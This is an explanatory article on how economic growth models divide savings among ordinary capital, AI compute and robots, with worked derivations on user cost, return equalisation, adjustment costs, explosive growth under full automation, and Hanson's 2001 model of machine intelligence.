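# How growth models divide savings among capital, compute and robots

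## What is divided and by what rules

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output, everything it produces in a year, changes over time. People consume part of the output and save the rest, which pays for investment in things that raise later output, such as buildings, machines and power plants. The share of output invested is the saving rate. Textbook growth models usually contain a single kind of capital, so the only decision in them is how much to save. Once machines can do work that used to require people, it also matters which kinds of capital the savings pay for.

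The models divide savings among up to three stocks. Ordinary capital is all produced equipment and structures except AI computers and robots. Compute is the stock of computer hardware that trains and runs AI, which modellers measure in operations per year or in dollars. Robots are machines that do physical work in place of people. Few models contain all three stocks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, has ordinary capital and compute but no separate stock of robots, while other models have robots but no compute. A model's allocation rule determines how it divides investment among its stocks.

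Much of the interest in these models comes from the prospect of explosive growth, which Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two to three years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

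### Stocks and depreciation

Every stock obeys the same bookkeeping:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t - \delta K_t + I_t$$

Next year's stock is this year's stock, less what wears out, plus what investors add. The depreciation rate δ is the fraction of the stock lost each year. *The Sensitivity of Capital Services Measurement* (Inklaar, 2008) uses this equation to estimate American capital from records of past investment.

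*GATE* calculates its starting figure for the world's ordinary capital in the same way. The world saves about 27 percent of an output of roughly 100 trillion dollars, or about 27 trillion a year. At a standard depreciation rate of 6 percent, that is just enough investment to maintain a stock of 27/0.06 = 450 trillion dollars. That estimate holds only if the stock is not growing. If it grows by 3 percent a year, investment has to cover growth as well as wear, and the same saving supports a stock of 27/0.09 = 300 trillion.

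Because types of capital also depreciate at different rates, their shares of investment differ from their shares of the total stock. Spending a dollar a year indefinitely on ordinary capital that loses 6.5 percent of its value a year, GATE's default for the model runs, maintains a stock worth about 15 dollars. The same spending on compute that loses 30 percent a year maintains a stock worth a little over 3 dollars. An economy could therefore put half its investment into compute and still hold most of its capital in buildings and machines.

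### Production functions and diminishing returns

A production function states how much output a given set of inputs yields. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas form:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is the output elasticity of capital, the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. GATE sets it at 0.35. In a competitive market α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, because each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit.

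Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but doubling capital alone, with α at 0.35, raises output by only 27 percent and lowers the marginal product of capital by 36 percent. Each further doubling of capital has the same percentage effects. Capital has diminishing returns because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it.

How hard they bite depends on how easily one input can stand in for another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to the other, buyers raise the quantity they use of it, again relative to the other, by ε percent. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, CES for short, lets the modeller choose the value:

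$$Y = \left[(AK)^{\rho} + (BL)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

*A* and *B* now stand for the efficiency of capital and of labour separately. At ε = 1 the CES form becomes Cobb-Douglas, and more capital can raise output without limit, though ever more slowly. When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and labour limits output to *BL* however much capital the economy accumulates. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey for non-economists, Trammell and Korinek (2020) cite estimates that put ε for capital and labour below 1.

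GATE applies the CES form to the tasks that make up human work, and gives an example of how strong the ceiling can be. If ρ is −0.5, labour is spread evenly over all tasks, and machines then supply an infinite amount of work on a third of them, the combined labour input rises only 2.25-fold, because the other two thirds of the tasks limit it. At GATE's default of −0.65, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.9.

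### Why growth can speed up

If capital alone cannot sustain growth, something else has to explain two centuries of it. The simplest models assume that the efficiency of labour rises at a steady rate and don't explain why; economists call such growth exogenous. Growth is endogenous when it results from decisions inside the model, such as how much to save or spend on research. The distinction matters here because investing more of our savings can increase some inputs, such as machines, but not others, such as people.

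Machines that replace labour remove that obstacle. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a shorter version of their survey for economists, take the extreme case in which capital substitutes perfectly for labour, so that output is *AK* + *BL*. *A* is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As capital becomes much larger relative to labour, the growth rate approaches *sA* − δ, where *s* is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. With a quarter of output saved and 6.5 percent depreciation, growth passes 30 percent a year once a machine can produce about one and a half times its own value annually. This growth requires no technological progress, and it accelerates if *A* also rises.

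Partial automation raises growth less. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat automation as a rise in capital's exponent α and find that output per person grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the growth rate of technology. The multiplier is 1.5 at α = 1/3 and 20 at α = 0.95, with land or some other fixed input accounting for the remaining 5 percent. They also stress a limit that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Tasks that are essential but hard to improve come to limit overall growth, so it can stay moderate even when machines do nearly everything.

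### User cost and equal returns

To decide between a building and a computer, an investor has to know what each costs to hold. Suppose an asset sells for *p*, loses a fraction δ of itself in a year, and a new one changes in price by a fraction *i* over the same year. The investor could instead lend the money at interest rate *r*. The asset does as well as the loan if its earnings over the year, *u*, satisfy

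$$u + (1-\delta)(1+i)\,p = (1+r)\,p$$

which rearranges to

$$u = p\,[\,r - i + \delta(1+i)\,] \approx p\,(r + \delta - i)$$

Here *u* is the user cost. The approximation on the right appears in the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians. Interest and price changes are both net of general inflation.

Investors buy more of any asset whose marginal product exceeds its user cost. As they do, diminishing returns drag the marginal product down, and they stop when the two match. For ordinary capital *K* and compute *C*, with *MP* for marginal product, that means

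$$\frac{MP_K}{p_K} - \delta_K + i_K \;=\; r \;=\; \frac{MP_C}{p_C} - \delta_C + i_C$$

Under return equalisation, the last dollar invested in each stock earns the same net return. With Cobb-Douglas production, this condition is enough to determine the ratio of the two stocks from their elasticities and user costs.

The OECD manual reprints American statisticians' depreciation rates, which are 2.47 percent a year for office buildings and 31.19 percent for computing machinery. If the interest rate is 5 percent and prices are steady, 1,000 dollars' worth of office building costs 50 dollars a year in interest and 24.70 in depreciation, so it must earn 74.70 to cover its costs. The same value of computing machinery loses 311.90 to depreciation and must earn 361.90. A computer that earns 300 dollars a year therefore loses its owner money, although that is about four times what the building must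 earn.

The gap depends heavily on the interest rate, which will not stay at 5 percent in an economy that grows explosively. Trammell and Korinek note that the interest rate has to equal the return on capital, since otherwise investors would move their money to whichever paid more.

| Interest rate | User cost of 1,000 dollars of office building (dollars a year) | User cost of 1,000 dollars of computers (dollars a year) | Ratio |
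|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 362 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 125 | 412 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 325 | 612 | 1.9 |

When interest rates are high, the cost of tying up money is much larger than the cost of wear, so a computer's short life is much less of a disadvantage.

Falling prices raise the user cost. If new computers get 20 percent cheaper each year, the user cost at 5 percent interest rises from 362 dollars to about 500. (The approximate formula gives 562; it overshoots when prices change this fast.) Obsolescence is the value an asset loses, while it still works, because newer ones are better or cheaper. A depreciation rate estimated from the resale prices of old machines may already include this loss, and in that case adding the price fall counts it twice. The OECD manual excludes changes in relative prices from depreciation for some purposes and allows them for others, and concludes that there may be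 no single correct measure.

Equal returns do not oblige anyone to buy some of everything. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, capital can take the form of equipment, which people work with, or of robots, which do the work of people. Investors build no robots at all until

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where 1/θ is the price of a robot that replaces one worker. With α at one third and a robot price of 200,000 dollars, the threshold is 100,000 dollars of equipment per worker. Below it, another dollar of equipment always earns more. Above it, investors buy both and the returns stay level. The robots need not get any cheaper for this to happen; it is enough that equipment accumulates and wages rise.

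The OECD manual defends return equalisation for expected, risk-adjusted returns on assets in the same firm or industry. Realised returns can still differ a good deal, and they are hard to observe for a single asset. A data centre's building, chips and power supply, for example, earn their income together.

### Three families of rule

The crudest way to divide investment is to assume the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu do this in a model with ordinary capital and AI workers. A fraction *s* of output goes into investment, and a fraction *f* of that goes to AI:

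$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f Y}{\bar c} - \delta_L L, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = s(1-f)Y - \delta_K K$$

*L* counts workers, human or digital, and *c̄* is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work. Applying the rule requires no forecast of prices, returns or technology. Aghion and colleagues similarly assume a constant rate of total investment in all their models. The historical record lends some support to a constant saving rate, which Trammell and Korinek describe as very roughly true of developed countries over the past century. No similar record supports a constant *f*. If AI workers become far more profitable than buildings, investors in the model keep dividing their money in the same proportions, even as the returns diverge.

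Return equalisation, reapplied each period, corrects that, but it requires more information: the current marginal products, the interest rate, the depreciation rates, and the price at which each asset will sell a year from now. Future prices are hard to estimate because next year's price of a power plant, for example, depends on what buyers then expect of the following decades. Many models avoid this difficulty by holding prices constant. The rule also does not determine total saving, so a modeller has to combine it with a saving rate or an account of how people choose one.

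The third family hands both decisions to a planner who looks ahead. The planner picks the whole path of consumption and investment to maximise discounted utility:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\,\frac{c_t^{\,1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt$$

Here *c* is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts later satisfaction, and η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Along the best path, consumption grows at (*r* − β)/η. GATE is a model of this kind, and by default it sets β to 5 percent and η to 1.45. At those values, the planner chooses 30 percent annual growth in consumption per person only when the net return on investment is about 48 percent, which is much higher than in the last row of the table above.

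In *GATE*'s basic version, the planner has to know everything in advance, including how much computation it will take to automate each task, decades before it is automated. Epoch AI considers this a drawback. In an optional version, the planner assigns probabilities to several possible automation curves. The curves are the same at first, but all except one level off before reaching full automation. As AI systems grow, the planner learns which curves are wrong and revises the plan. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce or delay investment in AI.

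If investors could expand and shrink every stock freely, this foresight would have little effect on how savings are divided. The planner would equalise returns each year, like everyone else, and would need foresight mainly to decide how much to save. The two rules divide savings differently when changing a stock is slow or costly.

### Adjustment costs and irreversibility

Adjustment costs are the extra expense of expanding a stock quickly: overtime, bidding wars for scarce suppliers, equipment bought before anyone is ready to use it. In *GATE*, adding an amount *x* to an ordinary capital stock *K* within a year costs

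$$x + \frac{a x^2}{2K}$$

with *a* equal to one year by default. Adding 10 percent to the stock carries a surcharge of 5 percent. Adding 100 percent carries a surcharge of 50 percent. For compute GATE uses a much steeper curve, with an exponent of 4 in place of 2, on the ground that chip supply chains are unusually hard to scale. Under its default settings, adding as much compute in a year as already exists costs ten times the basic price, and even replacing the 30 percent that wears out costs 2.3 times the basic price.

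Such costs change what "equal returns" means. The price in the user-cost formula now includes the surcharge on the last unit, so compute can earn far more than ordinary capital per dollar of basic price without attracting a surge of investment. These costs also make it worthwhile to start early. A planner who expects to need ten times as many chips in five years starts buying before the chips are profitable, to spread out the expansion, whereas an investor who looks only one year ahead waits and then pays the surcharge.

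Irreversibility limits how fast a stock can shrink. A firm with too many computers can sell some, but the economy as a whole cannot turn a data centre back into the food and labour that went into it. Total investment in a stock cannot fall below zero, so the stock cannot shrink faster than it wears out. With continuous depreciation at rate δ, it takes at least ln 2/δ years to halve. At GATE's default rates, that is about 11 years for ordinary capital and 2.3 years for compute.

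An overbuilt stock therefore earns less than the going return until the surplus is gone, and redirecting new savings cannot equalize returns any sooner. If 30 percent is the right depreciation rate for chips, a surplus of them mostly disappears within a few years. A surplus of power plants or factories can depress returns for a decade or more, so a forecast of AI progress is worth more to the people who finance power plants than to those who buy chips.

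## The split when machines can do all the work

Suppose AI systems can do every job that people now do. An economy can then use its savings to expand every input, including labour. In Appendix D of their review, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast such an economy could grow and what share of its investment should go to AI.

### AI workers and ordinary capital

Their production function is

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

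where *L* again includes AI workers. The letter α has changed sides. Here it is the output elasticity of labour, and equals 0.7. In the previous section's equations, and in Appendix C of the same paper, it belongs to capital. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions will get the answer to the allocation question backwards.

As before, a share *f* of investment buys AI workers, at an average cost of *c* dollars each. Erdil and Besiroglu look for a balanced growth path, on which both stocks and output all grow at one constant rate. If the two stocks depreciate equally fast, or so slowly that it hardly matters, they end up in the proportion in which investors buy them:

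$$\frac{L}{K} = \frac{f}{(1-f)\,c}$$

Putting this into the growth rate of either stock gives, with *s* for the saving rate and δ for the common depreciation rate,

$$g = \frac{A s}{c^{\alpha}}\, f^{\alpha}(1-f)^{1-\alpha} - \delta$$

The split affects growth only through the term $f^{\alpha}(1-f)^{1-\alpha}$, which is zero if all the money goes to one side. The term is largest when α/*f* = (1 − α)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = α. Growth is therefore fastest when the share of investment spent on AI workers equals the elasticity of labour, or 70 percent. The peak is fairly flat, so an economy that would grow by 30 percent a year with the best split would grow by about 28 percent with half its investment in AI, and 26 percent with nine tenths.

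To put numbers on growth itself, they take the American economy of 2019, with 180 million workers, 70 trillion dollars of capital and 20 trillion dollars of output. Ignoring depreciation, they get

$$g \approx 1262\, s\, c^{-0.7}$$

so growth reaches 30 percent if *c* is no more than $s^{10/7}$ × 150,000 dollars. Their estimate of *c* is 15,000 dollars, on the assumption that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that price, growth is about one and a half times the saving rate, and saving 20 percent of output is enough for explosive growth. If both stocks lose 30 percent of their value a year, the economy has to save 40 percent. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is at the high end of the estimates they cite, *c* is 150,000 dollars and even an economy that saved everything would only just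 reach 30 percent.

The paper sometimes calls *c* a running cost, but in the equations it is the purchase price of one more worker. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind the estimate, costs about 30,000 dollars and at 40 percent use does the work of about 1.6 brains. The hardware for one worker therefore costs about 19,000 dollars, and using that price for *c* raises the saving rate needed only from 20 to 23 percent. Electricity is then a yearly expense, which the model leaves out. Robots are a bigger omission. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about 100,000 dollars each. If every AI worker needed one, *c* would be 115,000 dollars and the economy would have to save 83 percent of its output.

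The mathematics predates its application to AI. Groth (2010), in *A note on B & S-style one- and two-sector models with human capital*, describes a textbook model that divides savings between machines and education in a proportion set by the same ratio of elasticities. Groth dislikes treating education this way because skills belong to one person and disappear when that person dies. AI workers don't have this problem. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe artificial labour as "labour-like in production, and capital-like in accumulation".

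Groth's note also gives the return on investment in such a model. With Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, a dollar in either stock earns about 1.50 dollars a year before depreciation. The economy grows by only 30 percent because it reinvests a fifth of that. People offered a return of 150 percent a year would be unlikely to keep saving at the usual rate, so explosive growth probably doesn't require AI as cheap as the bound on *c* implies.

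### Three stocks with different lifetimes

The extension from here to the end of the worked example is this reference's own derivation. Let output depend on ordinary capital, compute and robots, all measured in dollars at constant prices:

$$Y = B\,K_1^{a_1}K_2^{a_2}K_3^{a_3}, \qquad a_1+a_2+a_3=1$$

*B* measures how much output the stocks yield together. Stock *i* depreciates at rate $d_i$ and receives a share $x_i$ of total investment *sY*. When it grows at rate *g*, that investment has to cover both growth and wear, so

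$$x_i sY = (g+d_i)K_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K_i = \frac{x_i sY}{g+d_i}$$

Substituting the three stocks into the production function and cancelling *Y* leaves

$$(g+d_1)^{a_1}(g+d_2)^{a_2}(g+d_3)^{a_3} = B\,s\;x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}x_3^{a_3}$$

The left side rises with *g*, and the investment shares appear only on the right, so growth is fastest when the shares maximise $x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}x_3^{a_3}$. This happens when $x_i = a_i$, so the best shares don't depend on depreciation. If two stocks have equal elasticities, they get the same share of investment even if one wears out in three years and the other lasts thirty, but the one that wears out faster ends up smaller.

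Depreciation lowers the growth rate. In the two-stock economy, if an AI worker costs 15,000 dollars and 27 percent of output is saved, growth is about 41 percent without depreciation. It falls to about 19 percent if AI workers lose 30 percent of their value a year and ordinary capital loses 6.5 percent.

In one example, the elasticities are 0.35 for ordinary capital, 0.40 for compute and 0.25 for robots, and the depreciation rates are 6.5, 30 and 15 percent. These figures are illustrative because no one has measured the elasticities of a fully automated economy. Growth is fastest when investment is split 35, 40 and 25 percent. If that split produces 30 percent growth, equal thirds produce about 29 percent, and putting 80 percent into compute and 10 percent into each of the others produces about 15 percent.

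### Equal returns as growth accelerates

Investors do not set out to maximise growth. If they equalise returns instead, as in the previous section, each stock must earn the interest rate *r* plus its own depreciation. With Cobb-Douglas production a dollar of stock *i* earns $a_iY/K_i$, so

$$K_i = \frac{a_i}{r+d_i}\,Y, \qquad \text{investment in stock } i = a_i\,\frac{g+d_i}{r+d_i}\,Y$$

The share invested in each stock is now its elasticity times a fraction that depends on how fast the stock wears out. The fraction is below one whenever the interest rate *r* exceeds the growth rate *g*, and it is closer to one for stocks that wear out faster. Compute wears out quickly, so equalizing returns tilts investment towards it, by an amount that depends on the gap between *r* and *g*.

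In the worked example *r* is always four percentage points above *g*:

| Growth rate | Interest rate | Total saving (% of output) | Ordinary capital (% of investment) | Compute (%) | Robots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 81 | 30.5 | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 14% | 86 | 32.7 | 42.2 | 25.0 |
| 30% | 34% | 92 | 34.3 | 40.8 | 25.0 |
| 100% | 104% | 97 | 34.9 | 40.1 | 25.0 |

The rows describe economies with different technology, since *B* has to be about 2.2 times as high for 30 percent growth as for 3 percent. As growth accelerates, the split moves towards the elasticities, and the two rules' results converge.

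Investment replaces what wears out and adds to what exists. At 3 percent growth, replacement is 82 percent of all investment in the example, so the split depends heavily on how quickly each stock wears out. At 30 percent growth, replacement is only 35 percent, so differences in wear matter less. Most of the money pays for expansion, and adding a dollar's worth of chips costs the same as adding a dollar's worth of buildings.

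The split of the total stock changes more than the split of investment, and compute's share moves in the opposite direction. Between the 3 percent and 30 percent rows, compute's share of investment falls by more than three points, but its share of the total stock rises from 22 to 31 percent. This is because a slowly growing economy has decades of old buildings and power plants, while nearly everything in a fast-growing one is new, so long-lived assets make up less of the stock. Anyone who compares a model's investment shares with balance-sheet data could easily get the direction of change wrong.

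Total saving in the table looks absurd by today's standards. It follows from the planner's rule in the previous section, which makes the interest rate equal to the discount rate β plus η times the growth rate. Total saving is then

$$s = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{g+d_i}{\beta+\eta g+d_i}$$

When growth is very fast, β and the depreciation rates are small by comparison. Each fraction in the sum then approaches 1/η, and because the elasticities add up to one, so does the share of output saved. The table uses β = 0.04 and η = 1, so the limit is 100 percent. With *GATE*'s defaults of β = 0.05 and η = 1.45, saving is 73 percent of output at 3 percent growth and 72 percent at 30 percent, and it approaches 69 percent as growth rises further. An η of about 3.7 would lower the limit to 27 percent, roughly what the world saves now. If η is below 1, the growth rate exceeds the interest rate once growth is fast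 enough. The planner's problem then has no solution, because putting off consumption a little longer is always better.

The investment shares therefore approach the elasticities only if people save a great deal. If people save 27 percent whatever the return, the interest rate has to be far above the growth rate, at 56 percent when growth is 3 percent and about 158 percent when growth is 30 percent. Equal returns then give compute 57 percent of investment in the slow economy and 47 percent in the fast one. Compute's share still falls as growth rises, but even explosive growth leaves it well above compute's elasticity of 40 percent. The slow economy would eventually grow faster, by 4.3 percent a year, if it kept the same saving rate but divided investment according to the elasticities, though at first it would get less output, net of wear, from the same total capital.

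Which of these cases is closer to the truth may depend on who owns the machines. In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers, owners of capital and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed fraction of their income. Under full automation, wages no longer affect the economy's saving rate, which is the average of the two owner groups' rates, weighted by the elasticities of capital and artificial labour. Owners who save most of their income would move the economy towards the results in the table, while owners who spend most of it would keep returns high and compute's share large.

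### Poor substitutes, falling prices and increasing returns

Cobb-Douglas production is a convenient assumption and does a lot of the work above. With CES production, where the elasticity of substitution ε can differ from 1, the growth-maximising share of stock *i* becomes proportional to

$$b_i^{\,\varepsilon}\,(g+d_i)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $b_i$ is its weight in production. Depreciation drops out only at ε = 1. When the stocks are poor substitutes, a short-lived one needs extra investment just to stop it from holding back the rest. At ε = 0.5 the extra factor for compute relative to ordinary capital is 1.9 when growth is 3 percent and 1.3 when growth is 30 percent.

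Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, so 0.5 is plausible, though nobody knows whether it applies to chips and robots. Under equal returns, with weights chosen to match the first row of the table, an elasticity of 0.5 makes compute's share of investment fall from 44 percent at 3 percent growth to 36 percent at 30 percent growth. Ordinary capital's share rises from about 30 percent to nearly 40 percent. Faster growth raises interest rates, which increases the cost of holding a building proportionally more than the cost of holding a chip. If the economy cannot get by with fewer buildings, it has to spend more on them. If buildings and chips were perfect substitutes, the economy would instead spend less on whichever became relatively more expensive, and investing in both would make sense only if they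 were equally productive per dollar.

Any remaining human work could matter more than all of these factors. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), people still perform some tasks, and capital is a poor substitute for their work, so output has the ceiling described in the previous section. Growth then has to come from better technology. If technology also stops improving, the worked example applies in reverse. At zero growth, all investment goes to replacement, and compute takes 46 percent of it.

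Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. A falling price affects the split in the same way as faster depreciation, as in the user-cost formula. In the example, it raises compute's share of investment only from 44.2 to 45.4 percent at 3 percent growth. Its effect on growth is much larger. Each dollar buys more and more computation, which has the same effect as *B* doubling about every six years, so growth accelerates instead of settling at a steady rate.

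When the stocks are poor substitutes, the falling price of compute has nearly the opposite effect. At ε = 0.5, the ratio of compute's income to that of the other stocks falls with the square root of compute's price, so the ratio halves every five years. The economy uses more and more computation but spends a shrinking share of its savings on it, because buildings and robots have become the scarce inputs. Whether cheaper chips raise or lower compute's share of savings depends on ε, which economists have had no occasion to measure.

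Automation may also change the elasticities as it proceeds. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calculates the best path of AI investment in DICE-AI, a model of the economy and the climate. If AI only automates tasks, capital's share of income rises gradually, and the best rate of AI investment generally rises with it. If AI only speeds up innovation, the best rate declines because new ideas get harder to find. With both effects, the rate first falls and later rises. A fixed split of 35, 40 and 25 percent can at best describe the end of such a path.

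The remaining assumption is constant returns to scale, under which doubling every stock doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the case where it multiplies output by 2<sup>*n*</sup>, with *n* greater than 1. Investors in this version put money into each stock in proportion to its size, which keeps the ratios between the stocks constant. Without depreciation,

$$\frac{dY}{dt} \propto Y^{\,2-1/n}$$

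and output becomes infinite in finite time. If *n* is 1.2, the growth rate doubles whenever output rises 64-fold. Starting from 30 percent, the infinity is only 20 years away, which mainly tells us that some limit outside the equations has to bind before then. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that their investment rule need not be the best one. They need only show that some rule produces this kind of growth.

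Increasing returns change the growth rate more than they change the split. With Cobb-Douglas production, the exponents add up to *n*, and depreciation matters less as growth speeds up, so the growth-maximising shares tend to $a_i/n$. In the example, these limits are again 35, 40 and 25 percent if all three exponents rise in proportion. Markets may not produce this split, because paying every input its marginal product would cost more than total output. At least one input must earn less than its marginal product, and the shortfall need not be spread equally. If the increasing returns come from research, as in most growth theory, research is a fourth use of savings.

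### Sending every dollar to the best-paying stock

The split described so far assumes an economy whose stocks are already in proportion. An economy that has just automated its labour has far too few workers for its capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's American example, the growth-maximising ratio would match 70 trillion dollars of capital with about 11 billion workers, but the country starts with 180 million people. The obvious choice is to buy only AI workers until the economy reaches that ratio. Groth's model also begins with a period of complete specialisation, in which all investment goes into one type of asset.

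At a saving rate of 20 percent, and without depreciation, this period lasts about five and a half years. On paper, output grows about 100 percent a year at first, then slows to the balanced rate of 30 percent as the stocks come into proportion. In its first year the economy would buy roughly 430 million AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware, when they wrote, could run at most 100 million, so the assumption of a constant price fails almost immediately.

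What happens once the ratio is right depends on how quickly investors can redirect their spending. Shell and Stiglitz (1967), in *The Allocation of Investment in a Dynamic Economy*, study an economy with two kinds of capital, in which all investment goes to whichever has the higher market price. If investors expect prices to stay the same, the kind with the higher marginal product always has the higher price. The economy invests only in that kind until the two marginal products are equal, then invests in both in the proportion that keeps them equal. Investment does not swing back and forth, because the model runs in continuous time and investors correct any imbalance immediately.

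Real budgets come in lumps. Suppose the economy of the worked example, growing at 30 percent with every stock earning 34 percent, decides once a year and puts its entire investment into the stock with the highest net return. The returns start equal, so let compute go first:

| Year | Stock that gets all the investment | Net return afterwards: ordinary capital | Compute | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
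| 1 | Compute | 49% | 8% | 59% |
| 2 | Robots | 62% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | Ordinary capital | 23% | 76% | 19% |
| 4 | Compute | 41% | 20% | 44% |

A year's investment is bigger than any one of the stocks, so whichever stock receives it goes from scarce to abundant while the other two wear out. As a result, the best investment one year is the worst, or close to it, the next. After four years output is 2.6 times its starting level, compared with nearly 2.9 times under a steady split. The swings would be much smaller if investors decided every month. Long delays between ordering and delivery would make them larger, because investors would keep ordering a stock after enough of it was on the way.

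Depreciation helps to keep such cycles going. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) finds something similar in a model of the capabilities that an economy needs for different activities, where the best policy always targets the largest gap. Without depreciation, the economy closes its gaps one at a time, in order of scarcity. When capabilities depreciate, neglected ones erode until an earlier bottleneck returns, and investment can cycle among the same capabilities.

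Looking ahead does not necessarily solve this problem. In the main version of Shell and Stiglitz's model, investors correctly foresee the next moment's prices and count capital gains as part of the return. For given stocks of capital, only one set of starting prices leads to balanced growth. From any other, the economy ends up putting all its investment into the less productive kind of capital, because its owners avoid the losses that owners of the other kind are taking. The price of the more productive kind falls to zero in finite time. Anyone who looked far enough ahead would see that a productive machine was about to become free and would buy it before then, so long foresight rules out such paths. Shell and Stiglitz compare these paths to speculative booms and suspect that frictions usually prevent them, such as poor markets for used machines and investors' distrust of their own price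 forecasts.

Adjustment costs, a surcharge on rapid expansion, lead investors to spread their money well before any one stock is overbuilt, because the last dollar of a large purchase earns much less than the first. Under *GATE*'s default for ordinary capital, putting the example's entire investment into ordinary capital would lose 28 percent of the money to the surcharge. Investing only the share that ordinary capital gets in an ordinary year would lose 14 percent of that share.

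Building up one stock gradually also slows the growth of the others. *Adjustment Costs* models growth with physical and human capital. Human capital is especially expensive to expand quickly, so the return on machines stays low because workers lack the skills that would make them productive. In an automated economy, a shortage of robots could similarly keep down the return on chips that have no robots to control.

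Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay directly. In their Appendix E, actual investment moves gradually towards what people save, closing the gap at a rate *h* per year. If growth without the delay would be $g_0$, it becomes

$$g = \frac{h}{2}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{4g_0}{h}}-1\right)$$

They conclude that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, which seems to understate the effect. With $g_0$ at 30 percent and an average delay of two years (*h* = 0.5), growth is 21 percent. That is still seven times today's rate, but it no longer counts as explosive. The delay does not change the long-run split if it is the same for every stock, but it will differ between stocks if a power plant takes longer to build than a rack of chips.

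## The first models with computers and robots

The calculations so far assume that machines can already do every job. Several older models start with an economy in which people do nearly all the work and savers decide when a machine is worth buying. In these models, the split between machines and ordinary capital changes a great deal during automation, and not always in one direction.

### Falling computer prices

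The earliest of them dates from 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds two kinds of computer to a textbook growth model:

$$Y = A L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

*M* is the stock of ordinary computers, which make people more productive. *H* is human labour, and *U* is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. *K* is all other capital, including education. Both kinds of computer cost *P* per unit, and *P* falls at a constant rate π. Nothing wears out, and new capital is productive immediately.

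Investors equalise returns, so at an interest rate *r*

$$MP_K = r, \qquad MP_M = (r + \pi)P$$

This is the user-cost formula without a term for wear. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes π about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. At 5 percent interest, a computer has to earn 40 percent of its price each year, eight times as much as ordinary capital, because a buyer who waits gets the same machine for less.

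At first, savings go into ordinary capital and ordinary computers, which both complement people, and wages rise in step with output per person. Machine workers become worth buying once a person's wage reaches (*r* + π)*P*, where *r* is the interest rate, *P* is the price of a machine that does the same work, and π is the rate at which that price falls. At 5 percent interest, a machine that replaces someone earning 50,000 dollars a year is worth buying when it costs less than about 126,000 dollars. After that, investors can use computers either to complement people or to replace them, so both uses must earn the same return, and wages follow the price of computers. Unless interest rates climb very quickly, wages then halve every two years. People's incomes can still rise fast if they own a steady share of the machines.

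Steady growth before and after the change is

$$g_{\text{before}} = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma\pi}{1-\beta-\gamma}, \qquad g_{\text{after}} = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)\pi}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of general technology and $g_H$ that of population. Hanson sets them at 1 and 1.5 percent, with α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Growth is then 4.3 percent a year before machine workers and 45 percent after, when output doubles every 18 months. Part of the jump comes from the numerator: the input that improves fastest used to have an exponent of 0.02 and now has one of 0.27. That alone would raise growth to about 22 percent. The rest comes from the denominator, which shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 because savings can now buy labour as well as capital.

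So growth ends up somewhat faster than the 35 percent rate at which computing improves. The gap depends on the 0.23, which measures how far the model falls short of constant returns to scale. When Hanson raises all three exponents by a fifth, and lowers $g_A$ to keep the starting growth rate the same, the new doubling time drops from 18 months to less than six. With constant returns the denominator is zero and growth never reaches a steady rate, as happened in the previous section when compute kept getting cheaper. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to keep growth steady and the estimates conservative, but the result is so sensitive to the exponents that it can't establish much beyond the direction and rough size of the change.

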